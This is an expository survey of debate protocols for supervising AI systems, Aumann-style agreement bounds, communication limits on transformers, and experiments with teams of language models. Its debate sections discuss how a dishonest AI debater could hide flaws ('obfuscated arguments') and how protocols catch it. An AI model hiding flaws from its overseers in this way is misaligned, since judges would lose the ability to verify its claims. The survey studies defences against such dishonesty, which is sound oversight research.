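In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems with debates of this kind. Two systems, each trained to win, answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human decides which gave more true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they present as something to test.

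Their example for the halving method is a claim about how many primes are below some large number. The claimant gives the count for each half of the range, the critic picks the half with the wrong count, and this repeats until the judge only has to check whether a single number is prime. More generally, they show that debates with polynomially many turns can settle any problem in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly and the judge can do a polynomial amount of computation. HCH can also solve these problems but has to explore the whole tree of subquestions, whereas a debate follows only one path through it.

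Irving and colleagues tested debate in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74.4% if the liar could leave the choice open. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't alter them. Debate needs this restriction because a judge who can't verify anything the debaters reveal can't settle the last claim.

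### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how few bits a judge has to read, counting both the input and the debaters' statements. They assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power and see the whole input.

If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log n bits. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, can look at fewer than 2^k different places across all possible debates. If an input bit is never among those places, changing it can't change the verdict. So for the parity of a million bits, the judge must read at least about 20. Letting the judge toss coins and err with probability at most one third lowers the minimum by at most three bits.

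The judge can get close to this minimum by cross-examination. The claimant writes down the value of every gate in a circuit that computes the answer, and the critic names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name of that gate and the values of the gate and its two inputs, which takes log s + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates. Parity needs about a million gates if each can compute the parity of two bits, so the judge reads about 23 bits instead of 42, but the claimant has to write about a million bits instead of 21.

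Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that O(log n) bits are enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with limited extra help that depends only on the input's length. Proving that a problem in NP needs log n + 6 bits would show that its circuits need at least 8n gates. The best circuit lower bound they knew of was about 5n, so a small improvement in the debate lower bound would have been a breakthrough for circuits.

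These figures include only what the judge reads. In the parity debate, the critic must also know which half is wrong, which requires counting every bit.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Sometimes both debaters can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes and the claimant says that x is prime. The claimant divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows x is not prime, so they know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But to identify a false claim, the critic would have to narrow down where a factor of x lies, and nobody has published a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. The critic can only guess, and will probably pick a true claim.

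Beth Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments on debate. It doesn't affect the results about PSPACE, because they assume that the critic can solve any subproblem, which real AI systems can't do.

One solution is to make the claimant write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols in which the claimant records every step of a computation, the critic points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that one. For a computation of T steps, an honest debater does work proportional to about T log T, and the number of human judgements doesn't depend on T. The critic can find a mistake by going through the steps, but the method doesn't work if the full argument is too long to write. For example, a claimant who says that x has no factors would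 have to write out far too many divisions.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this to human judgements that vary from one person to the next. The number of judgements needed then grows with K², where K measures how much a small change in the judgements can affect the answer. If the answer is the parity of T nearly certain judgements, K is about T, so debate needs more judgements than asking for all of them would.

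### Arguments that survive small errors

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the critic estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of looking for the false one. The claimant then picks a subclaim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and the claimant earns more the further off the estimate turns out to be.

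In the example with x, the critic can give each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing a factor, ignoring that some ranges are likelier than others. A claimant who can't find the factor will probably pick a range without one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the claimant splits that range in the same way, the next estimate is off by about one point, so the claimant gains very little by hiding the flaw.

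An honest claimant can also lose under these rules, because the guarantee for honest claimants holds only if there is a stable argument for the claim. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this.

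The guarantee against dishonest claimants holds only on average over many questions. The critic also needs more computing power than the claimant, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a simpler protocol that works for every question. The claimant divides the claim into q subclaims and states an answer to each. The critic then gives each subclaim a weight t_i of at least 0, so that any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total is

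ρ = min (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q).

If ρ is above an agreed limit, the claimant loses for relying on too delicate an argument. Otherwise, the critic picks subclaim i with probability t_i/ρ. If the claimant's conclusion is false, reversing all the false answers would change it, so their weights sum to at least 1. The critic therefore picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ, even without knowing which answers are false. After d levels, the chance of catching the claimant is at least 1/ρ^d.

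Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and the claimant says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so a random check finds one about a quarter of the time, and ρ is about 4. With three levels of such claims, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false conclusion, and about 300 debates have a 99% chance. Checking everything would take 970,299 judgements. If the claimant says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake among them would overturn it, so ρ is 50.

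Reversing any one answer always changes the parity, so each t_i must be at least 1 and ρ equals q. Splitting the bits in half at each of 20 steps makes ρ^d equal to 2^20, which is as many debates as there are bits. Li and colleagues prove that this can't be improved if the checkers can learn the answers at the bottom of the tree only by asking for them. The judge and an honest critic together need at least about 839,000 of 2^20 such answers to be right about their parity 90% of the time. The 42-bit debate avoids this requirement only because the critic already knows every answer. AI systems that can reliably predict human judgements might be in that position, and people would then have to make only one judgement themselves.

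### Agreement between honest reasoners

Debate assumes that one side may be lying. If both sides are honest, they might compare opinions until they agree. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start with the same prior (the same probabilities before they learn anything) can't knowingly disagree. If each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the estimates must be equal.

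Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two people can get close to agreement quickly. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the bound as on the order of 1/(δε²) messages for them to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound doesn't depend on how much either person knows.

A short argument explains this. Suppose Alice and Bob are estimating a quantity between 0 and 1. Alice announces her estimate a, and Bob uses it to update his own estimate to b. Since they share a prior and Bob now knows a, his new estimate equals a on average for each value of a. It follows that

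average of b² − average of a² = average of (b − a)².

If b and a still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the right-hand side is at least δε². The same holds when Bob announces b and Alice updates. The average square cannot exceed 1, so they can keep disagreeing this much for at most 1/(δε²) messages. To come within 0.1 with probability 90%, they need at most about 1,000 messages, regardless of how much each has read. Estimates rounded to a few bits also work, with a larger constant in the bound.

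Agreeing on an estimate is much easier than computing the right answer. The two people with the connector types both say 50% at the start, so they agree before they have learned anything from each other. If Alice and Bob hold random strings of 1,000 bits, each will put the probability that the inner product is odd at almost exactly 50%. They agree without exchanging a bit, but they need to exchange at least 495 bits to be right even 51% of the time. Aaronson's theorem is therefore compatible with all the lower bounds on computing the answer. Two people who share a mistaken prior can also agree on an estimate that is badly wrong.

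### Nayebi's bounds

People and AI systems may not share a prior, and they may have to agree about many things. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies N agents, some human and some AI, with M objectives. Each objective f_j gives a score between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the world, and there are D states. The agents have to reach a point where, for every objective j and every pair of agents i and k,

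Pr( |E_i[f_j] − E_k[f_j]| ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ,

where E_i[f_j] is agent i's estimate of the score. The distance between their priors, ν, is 0 if they share one. Leaving out constants, the main bounds are as follows.

| Bound | What it covers |
|---|---|
| at least M N² log(1/ε) bits | every protocol |
| at least M N² (ν + log(1/ε)) bits | protocols that don't leave the agents' beliefs further apart than they began |
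| at least M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits | protocols that first build a common prior in a particular way, with each bit changing the likelihoods by at most a constant factor |
| at most M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages | a protocol that Nayebi describes |

Nayebi concludes from the first bound that encoding all human values in AI systems is intractable. But the bound is small unless the list of objectives is enormous. For ten agents, 100 objectives and ε = 0.01, it is about 66,000 bits, or a few pages of text. It becomes prohibitive if there are exponentially many separate objectives, for instance one for every state of the world. The theorem doesn't show that human values require that many. The second bound adds little, because ν is at most 1 and log(1/ε) is 6.6 in this example.

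The third bound is much larger because of D. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe the world, D is about a million, and with ν = 0.1 the same agents need about a billion bits. With 100 such facts, no feasible exchange would be enough. Aaronson's bound does not depend on D because the two people start with a common prior. However, the third bound applies only to agents who build a common prior by Nayebi's method, so another method might need fewer bits.

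All three lower bounds are for the worst case. They show that some objectives and priors require this much communication, but a person and a model that has already learned a great deal from human writing may need less.

Nayebi also considers agents with limited computing power, who estimate each other's beliefs by sampling. For two agents and one objective, with very loose requirements, the upper bound on the number of operations in one protocol has about 19 trillion digits, though agreement may not take that long. A separate lower bound shows that if two agents disagree only about an event with a probability of around one in a million, they may need about a million samples to notice. Nayebi infers that oversight can't cover every rare situation and should concentrate on the dangerous ones.

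The agents in these theorems report their estimates honestly, apart from some random noise in the version with limited computing power. The condition for agreement compares their estimates only with each other, not with the true value of f_j, so a person and an AI system could meet it for every objective while both were wrong about what a plan would do.

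## Bounds on what a single transformer can combine, 2020–2026

Most of the theorems so far allow each party unlimited computation on whatever it has received. A language model that answers in a single pass is more limited, because only narrow channels connect the different parts of its prompt. We can cut a prompt in two as we cut a tree, and the same kind of proof then limits what one node can compute, even from text that is entirely in its prompt.

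### What an attention head carries

Large language models are usually transformers. A transformer divides a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token's position. Each layer of the network updates these lists. Within a layer, information moves between positions only through attention heads. To update position t, a head turns the list at every position j into d numbers, v_j, gives that position a weight r_j that depends on the lists at t and j, and computes the weighted average

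y_t = (Σ r_j v_j) / (Σ r_j).

In models that write from left to right, the sums include only position t and the positions before it.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, use the fact that several people can compute the numerator and denominator of softmax attention in pieces. Suppose Faye holds some of the tokens. For each head, she contributes d numbers to the numerator and one to the denominator. If the layer has H heads and each number has p bits, the information that position t receives about Faye's tokens fits in H(d + 1)p bits, however many tokens she has. For a layer with 96 heads, d = 128 and 16-bit numbers, that is 198,144 bits, about as much as 25,000 characters of text.

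### Composing two functions

Suppose a prompt lists one of n parts for each of n orders, then one of n shelves for each part, and ends with the question "Which shelf holds the part for order 23?" To answer, the model has to compose two functions, g from orders to parts and f from parts to shelves. Peng and colleagues split the prompt among three players. Faye gets the list for f, Grace gets the list for g, and Xavier gets the question. All three know the order number. Faye and Grace can each send a message to Xavier, but not to each other.

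Grace only has to name the part. Faye doesn't know which part it is, so she is in the same position as the ledger holder who must write a summary before hearing the question. There are n^n possible lists of shelves, so by the same argument as for the ledger, she must send at least n log n bits (logarithms are to base 2) for Xavier always to be right. If a single layer could always give the right answer at the token for the order number, Faye could just send Xavier her share of the sums. So the layer must satisfy

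H(d + 1)p ≥ n log n.

The layer with 96 heads fails this test once n passes about 14,350. At six words per entry, the two lists would then total about 170,000 words. A small layer with 12 heads and d = 64 fails at about 1,200 entries. Roughly, when p is close to log n, a layer starts to fail when the number of entries in each list exceeds the total number of values its heads pass on.

A layer that fails the test can still answer some questions correctly. When the two functions are random, it is wrong with probability at least R/(3n log n), where R is the shortfall, n log n − H(d + 1)p. This bound is about 10% for the large layer and 20,000 entries, and it can never exceed one third. No proof that uses only the size of Faye's message can give a much higher bound, because she could send as many exact entries as fit, and Xavier would then be wrong at most about 31% of the time in this example.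 If the list has a pattern, for example because one shelf holds everything, she needs far fewer bits.

The proof barely uses Grace's list, so, as Peng and colleagues point out, it also covers a prompt that lists many people's birthplaces and ends "where was Einstein born?", if the answer must appear at the last token. An attention head can easily find one entry when the position it serves already holds the name to search for. The last token doesn't hold Einstein's name when the layer begins, and it receives the name too late to use it in that layer. A second layer solves this by acting as another round of communication. For order 23, the first layer fetches the part, and the second uses it to find the shelf.

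Peng and colleagues offer the theorem as a partial explanation of why language models invent false answers, and they give examples of models failing to compose functions on much shorter lists. But those models had many layers, so a bound for one layer can't explain their mistakes. Peng and colleagues call the examples anecdotal and say the argument breaks down for multiple layers.

*Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) applies the same reduction to a single layer of another design, the state-space model, which reads a text in order and carries forward a summary of fixed size.

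### Parity and matching

Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that transformers can't recognise parity or balanced parentheses in inputs of every length. For parity, the difficulty comes from averaging rather than communication, since one bit is enough across any cut. Changing one of N tokens always flips the parity, but it changes an average over all of them by only about 1/N. With a million tokens, the network has to turn differences of about a millionth into opposite answers. According to Peng and colleagues, Hahn's limits seem to apply only to unrealistically long inputs, and other researchers have shown transformers that compute these functions reliably for practical purposes.

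In 2023, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky found a problem that a single layer cannot solve even on much shorter prompts. The layer receives a list of whole numbers and has to find three that add up to a multiple of a large number M. Their proof relies on the lower bound for disjointness. For example, suppose Alice and Bob each have a set of numbers between 1 and 100, and M is 10,000. They make a list that contains 0, the number 1,000 + i for every i in Alice's set, and the number 9,000 − i for every i in Bob's. Three entries can add up to a multiple of 10,000 only if they are 0, 1,000 + i and 9,000 − i for the same i, so the list has such a triple exactly when the sets share an element.

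With larger numbers, the same construction works for sets drawn from n elements. If one layer could solve the problem, Alice and Bob could decide disjointness by exchanging their shares of its sums, so H(d + 1)p must be at least a constant times n. A single layer can solve the version with two numbers because each number determines its only possible partner. With three numbers, the partner also depends on another number that isn't yet available at that position.

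### Several layers

Counting the bits that cross one cut gives no useful bound for a transformer with several layers, because every position after the cut receives its own message. If 10,000 tokens follow the cut, the layer with 96 heads can carry almost two billion bits across it, far more than the text before the cut is likely to contain.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) uses a game with many players, each holding one part of the prompt. The game has L epochs, one for each layer, and message sizes are based on B = 2Hdp bits. Between epochs, the players can do unlimited computation on what they have collected. Information moves only forwards through the prompt, so when the question comes at the end, the players with earlier parts never learn it and can't start work on the entries it needs.

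"Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer" (2024) proves that, for any fixed L, an L-layer decoder-only transformer needs Hdp to grow at least as fast as some positive power of the prompt's length to compose L functions in sequence. Hdp is the number of attention heads times their dimension times the bits of precision. With one more layer, an exponentially smaller Hdp is enough for the same task. This was the first lower bound for multi-layer decoder-only transformers that didn't rely on an unproved assumption. However, the power can depend on L, so the theorem doesn't show that a model with dozens of layers will fail on prompts of ordinary length.

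For one idealised class of transformers, cutting the input once gives a strong bound. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) restricts how the network can use a symbol's position. Suppose Alice holds the first N symbols of an input and Bob holds the next N. Under these restrictions, C log N bits from Alice are enough for Bob to compute every value the network produces in his half, where C depends on the network but not on N. This works because the positions fall into a limited number of groups by their queries and keys, so Alice doesn't have to describe each position separately.

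Checking whether the two halves are identical takes N bits of communication if the parties never err, so no transformer in this class can do it for every N. When each half has a million symbols, N is a million but log N is only about 20. An ordinary transformer may not meet the restrictions, for example because it uses a different code for every position, so the bound may not apply to it.

### Writing intermediate steps

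A language model generates one token at a time, each time running on the prompt plus everything it has written so far. A model that writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought) can therefore use the result of one lookup to start the next. In the shelf example, it can write down the part for order 23 and then search for that part. With 20,000 parts, a part's name takes 15 bits, while Faye's whole list takes about 286,000 bits.

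A chain of K functions needs about one written step for each, as long as every step is a lookup that the model can do. Peng and colleagues ask whether a single layer could manage with far fewer. They divide the table of a function between Alice and Bob, so that applying the function repeatedly becomes pointer chasing, the problem of following references that alternate between the parties. To imitate one written step, each party sends the other their share of the sums. R steps therefore give a protocol with 2R rounds and 2R × H(d + 1)p bits. If R is too small, the protocol breaks the lower bound for pointer chasing. It follows that some chains need at least a constant times

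√(n / (Hdp))

written steps, where n is the number of entries.

This bound grows without limit, but slowly. For the layer with 96 heads and a million entries, the square root is about 2.3. The proof uses chains whose length is only a hundredth of the square root, so a chain of ten functions would need a table of nearly 200 billion entries. The theorem shows that no fixed number of written steps is enough for every table, but it places almost no restriction on tables that would fit in a real prompt.

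*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies the number of steps more directly. It proves lower bounds, tight up to logarithmic factors, for a range of algorithmic problems. The results are for hard attention, where a head attends only to the position with the highest score, and they don't automatically carry over to models that average over all positions.

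Part of the motivation was that circuit theory seemed to overestimate what transformers can do. Parity and multiplication are both in TC⁰, the class of problems that polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits can solve if their gates can count. Membership in TC⁰ therefore couldn't explain why transformers in experiments seem to need to write out intermediate steps for these problems.

One way to compute parity is to write the running result after every bit, which takes a million steps for a million bits. If 1,000 leaves of a tree each process 1,000 bits at the same time and the root combines their answers, the longest sequence has about 2,000 steps.

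### Bounds that rest on an assumption

The bounds on composition, matching and written steps hold whether or not the major conjectures about computing time are true. Peng and colleagues also give a result for transformers with any fixed number of layers, but it depends on a conjecture about memory. They show that a worker can reproduce a transformer's single pass on N tokens with about log N bits of memory, by recomputing each number in the lower layers whenever a higher layer needs it. The transformer therefore can't solve any problem that needs more memory than this.

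Derivability and circuit evaluation are two problems that transformers may be unable to solve in a single pass. Derivability asks whether a series of permitted steps leads from a starting point to a goal. Transformers can't solve it in a single pass on every input if L ≠ NL, where L is the class of problems solvable in logarithmic memory and NL is the class solvable in logarithmic memory by a machine that can guess each step correctly. For circuit evaluation, the weaker assumption L ≠ P is enough, where P is the class solvable in polynomial time. These limits apply only when the number of dependent steps exceeds about log N for an input of N tokens, which is 20 for a million tokens. They also don't cover a model that writes out its steps.

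Other results about transformers concern running time, and some of their assumptions failed in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, is about 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition requires at least one of three variables to have the value specified for it. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) concerns the same problem with k variables in each condition. Under SETH, for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves the problem in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. SETH implies ETH, so if ETH is false, SETH is also false.

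OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced on October 26 that the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later, with a method that an internal Claude model had found on October 16 without human input. Both companies had Lean-verified proofs. In November, John D. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

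Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent in OpenAI's running time as a constant times

n · log log n / √(log n).

This exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n, but that is enough to refute ETH. Ignoring the constant, it is still about 0.97n for a million variables and falls to n/2 only at 2^256 variables.

The refutation doesn't weaken any communication bound. The proof already lets Faye solve any problem instantly, and she still doesn't know which shelf Xavier needs, so a faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't help her. The refutation also doesn't settle whether L ≠ NL, because that conjecture is about memory.

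Attention on N tokens compares about N² pairs of positions, and several proofs that no method can be much faster assumed SETH. Those proofs now start from a false premise, but according to Computational Complexity, the consequences of SETH may still be true. One consequence is that the orthogonal vectors problem, which asks whether any two of n sets have no element in common, takes nearly n² time when the sets are drawn from many more than log n elements. The proof of this converts k-SAT into orthogonal vectors, so a fast method for k-SAT doesn't provide one for orthogonal vectors. A bound on attention that assumes only that orthogonal vectors is hard therefore remains valid as a conditional result.

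The matching problem of Sanford and colleagues is closely related to 3SUM, which asks whether three numbers on a list add up to zero. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a text from two years earlier, which it introduces as dated. According to that text, it was widely believed that no algorithm can solve 3SUM in much less than n² time. The one-layer bound on matching doesn't depend on this conjecture, because it follows from the lower bound for disjointness.

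## Teams of language models with divided inputs, 2024–2026

Researchers have built many systems in which language models share the work on an input that one model can't hold or combine in a single pass. The theorems assume parties with unlimited computing power, but these models leave facts out, miscount and stop too early, so when a team fails, the cause may not be a limit on its messages.

### Three kinds of task

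Rizvi-Martel and colleagues study teams of identical transformers with a fixed number of layers and heads. An input of N tokens is split equally among w agents. At each step, an agent either writes a token of its own reasoning or sends a token to one or all of the others, and each recipient adds it to its context. Size is the total number of steps the agents take, and depth stands in for elapsed time.

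Dividing work among a team of models can't reduce the total by more than a constant factor. A single model with the whole input can write everything the team would write, putting an agent's name before each token to track whose turn it is. This takes about twice as many tokens as the team uses.

The other limit is that a team's speedup over a single model can grow with input length only if the number of messages grows too. Suppose ten messages were always enough, even when each agent holds a single token. Each agent would then have a bounded amount to process, which a transformer can do in a few extra layers without writing anything. A single model with the whole input could therefore do all the agents' private work at once and write out only the ten messages, so the team would be faster by at most a constant factor.

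This leaves three kinds of task, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues give an example of each. The table leaves out constants.

| Task | Size | Depth | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up one entry | w | constant | constant |
| State tracking, including parity | N | N/w + log w | w |
| Following k references | at most w × k | k | k |

In a lookup, every agent has the key and one of them holds the matching entry. Attention can find that entry directly, so a single agent needs only a few steps. A team can search a longer list than one agent could hold, but it isn't faster, and its total work grows with the number of agents because each must search its own part. The number of messages is constant only if agents that find nothing send no message.

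State tracking means working out the combined effect of a sequence of operations, such as swaps of five balls between five bins. Parity is the simplest case and needs only one-bit messages. Each agent processes its own chunk of the input, then they combine their results in pairs. For a million bits, 1,000 agents need a depth of about 1,010 and send about 1,000 messages. This is close to the best possible for parity and many similar problems. Every agent has to send something because its chunk can always change the answer.

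The time saved on parity comes from a weakness of transformers. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues point out that agents with unlimited computing power would need only a constant number of steps for either lookup or parity. A transformer can look up an entry almost at once but has to write out about N steps to compute parity, so several agents can finish sooner by dividing those steps.

The third task consists of questions such as "Who is the supervisor of the boss of John?", with the facts spread among the agents. A manager asks every agent who John's boss is, the agent holding that fact answers "Mary", and the manager then asks who Mary's supervisor is. As in pointer chasing, no agent can look for the second fact before learning the first. If two agents hold alternate links of the chain, they must exchange a number of bits proportional to k. Each message carries about log(N + k) bits, so the depth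 is at least about k/log(N + k), regardless of how many other agents take part.

Some teams give every agent the whole input and take a vote. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compare voting with the tree for computing the parity of N bits when no agent may write more than about log N tokens. The tree needs N agents, while voting needs at least 2^(N^c), where the constant c depends on the number of layers and heads. In the proof, c is 1/(4d), where d is the depth of a circuit that imitates one agent. With d = 5 and a million bits, the lower bound is only about 4 agents, so the theorem rules out voting only for extremely long strings.

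### Tests with Llama models

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested these methods on two of Meta's models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 100 runs in most experiments. A program routed the messages, so each model only had to do its own step. They compared the methods with a vote among eight agents that each read the whole input.

For lists of 64 to 512 entries, voting was about as accurate as dividing the list, and sometimes more accurate. Dividing the list was more accurate for longer lists, up to 2,048 entries. In a related test, the models had to find one sentence about San Francisco in a long collection of essays. Accuracy fell as the text grew when the models voted, but not when each model read a chunk of it.

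On parity, with strings of 16 to 512 bits, the tree was consistently more accurate than voting, especially on long strings. Depth generally fell as the number of messages increased, as the theory predicts. With very many messages, it rose slightly again because the models repeated the question and explained the procedure every time.

One-bit messages were enough for the tree, so its mistakes came from the nodes. The smaller model sometimes flipped bits or ignored its instructions. Suppose each call is independently wrong 1% of the time and the string has 256 bits. If each node combines two values, the tree makes 255 calls, and by the earlier formula the final answer is right about 50% of the time. With four values per node it makes 85 calls and is right 59% of the time, and with 16 it makes 17 calls and is right 85% of the time. But a node that reads more values is more likely to miscount.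 In tests with two, four and eight values per node, four worked best.

For chains of references, each worker held 20 facts out of 100, 200 or 500, and the questions had 4 to 20 links. Asking one link at a time was generally more accurate than voting, though voting sometimes did better on the shortest chains. The advantage of asking one link at a time grew with the number of links. With 500 facts and 20 links, the 25 workers answer a total of 500 small questions, and nearly all the correct replies are "Not Found". A single false positive can make the rest of the chain wrong.

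### What a probability leaves out

Chu and Shen, whose connector example opened this account, separate three things a team needs. The message format must be able to carry the necessary information (sufficiency), the sender must choose the right facts (selection), and the reader must use them correctly (utilization). They mostly tested two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, on artificial tasks for which they could calculate the best possible prediction.

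To measure sufficiency, they use log loss, which is −log p if a reader gave probability p to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, a certain and correct prediction costs 0, and a 50% prediction costs 0.693. Let Y be the outcome, U all the private evidence, S what everyone knows and P the agents' exact individual probabilities. The unavoidable cost of sending only probabilities is

Δ = I(Y; U | S, P),

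the information that the evidence still gives about Y once everyone knows the probabilities. For two equally likely connector types, this is 0.693, the whole of the uncertainty.

In the sensor example, Δ is 0. Suppose a machine is as likely to be faulty as not. A public inspection that is right 75% of the time reports a fault, and so do three private sensors that are each right 70% of the time. The inspection alone gives odds of 3 to 1 that the machine is faulty. Each agent combines the inspection with one sensor and gets odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5%. Multiplying the three agents' odds gives 343 to 1, which counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the two extra counts and gives the correct odds of about 38 to 1, or 97.4%. With this correction, both Qwen models reached the best possible prediction for all 32 patterns of readings.

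The same method failed when the agents had to decide whether a product fitted an order. Each order specified a connector type, a capacity and a temperature rating, each with two possible values. The team was right in 44 of 60 cases when it used pooled probabilities, and in all 60 when a simple rule forwarded the specifications to a reader. Both Qwen models had calculated their own probabilities exactly, so the errors came from the format. Only 18 of the 64 possible combinations of order and product fit, so always answering "no" would be right for the other 46, about the same proportion as with pooled probabilities.

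Chu and Shen then varied how much information the probabilities left out. Two agents each had a noisy sensor and one bit of a code, and the parity of the two bits was a further clue. Neither bit was informative alone, so neither could affect its agent's probability. In nine versions of this task, the extra loss from pooling probabilities with the larger model was within 0.020 of Δ. One more bit from each agent would have removed that loss.

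### Asking first

In the lookup test, one agent held a manual with 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries and another had an error code. The agents could deliver at most 64 tokens in total. When the agent with the code asked first, both Qwen models were right in all 100 cases. When the manual's holder had to send entries without knowing the code, the reader was right in 74. About seven entries fit within the limit, and they included the one needed in 29 cases, so the reader usually had to guess. When everyone knew the code from the start, both methods were right every time.

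The 64-token limit did not force these errors, although the result resembles the gap between one-way messages and conversation for the INDEX problem. Each entry was sent in a form such as "E017=1", so a full 64-entry manual took 460 tokens, but it contains only 64 bits, which fit in 16 hexadecimal digits. When a program sent the manual in that form, the manual and the code together took at most 33 tokens, and the larger model was right in all 50 cases tested, so asking first had no advantage.

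With 1,024 entries, the complete manual took up to 251 tokens. Chu and Shen raised the limit to 256 tokens, and the whole manual and the code arrived every time. The reader was still wrong in three of 25 cases, while asking first gave 25 correct answers with only 28 delivered tokens. When they repeated the test with identical prompts but let the reader write up to 32,768 tokens of reasoning instead of 4,096, it answered all 25 correctly. The sample is small, but a lower bound on communication cannot explain errors by a reader who already has all the information.

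Asking first reduced communication but not computation. For the manuals with 1,024 entries, it required models to process about 42,600 tokens per case, eight times as many as sending the whole manual with the smaller reasoning allowance. A designer who pays for every token a model reads or writes might therefore prefer to send the whole manual.

Some agents also left out information that would have fit in their messages. When Google's small Gemma model was supposed to ask first, it omitted the code in 32 of 50 exchanges. It answered correctly in 35 of the 50 cases, compared with 37 when the manual's holder sent entries without being asked. It was right in all 16 cases where both the code and the right entry arrived. Qwen3.5-9B omitted the code much less often, but when it did, the reader usually gave a wrong answer with complete confidence.

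Instructions could also make a message too short. When the agents checked orders by taking turns, one Qwen model was right in 50 of the 60 cases and the other in 53. The first speaker could use up to 21 tokens, and its three relevant facts fit in 19, but the prompt advised it to send at most two facts. In all 17 errors, at least one necessary fact was missing.

### Facts that nobody mentions

In those tests, the agents knew what they needed to learn from each other, but many teams have to discover that for themselves. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a test based on a type of experiment that psychologists have used on human groups since 1985. Every agent gets the same set of shared facts, which favour a wrong choice, and some private facts, which together with the other agents'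 private facts show which choice is right. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All of them know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. The right choice is North Hill, which people can still reach by its driveway, and the agents could work this out if each shared its extra fact in one short sentence.

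Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 65 tasks. Teams whose members each had only some of the facts were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The best team, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. From 200 computer-written tasks, the researchers kept the 57 on which GPT-4.1 agents did well with all the facts but badly with only some of them, before any discussion. The results therefore show that teams can fail in this way, but not how often they would in ordinary work. All the models are also more than a year old.

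To find out why the teams failed, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round of each of 18 tasks. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents had room to share the decisive facts and could use them once they had them, so most of the failures came from not sharing those facts rather than from a message limit or poor reasoning.

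More discussion didn't solve this. On three of the tasks, GPT-4.1 teams were right 23.3% of the time after 15 rounds and 13.3% after 20. Telling them that their information differed raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Larger teams also did worse. Teams of seven agents were right 2.3% of the time, but that figure comes from only five tasks. Human groups had similar but milder trouble. On the same three tasks, they were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of such experiments that found people discuss what everyone knows much more than what only one of them knows.

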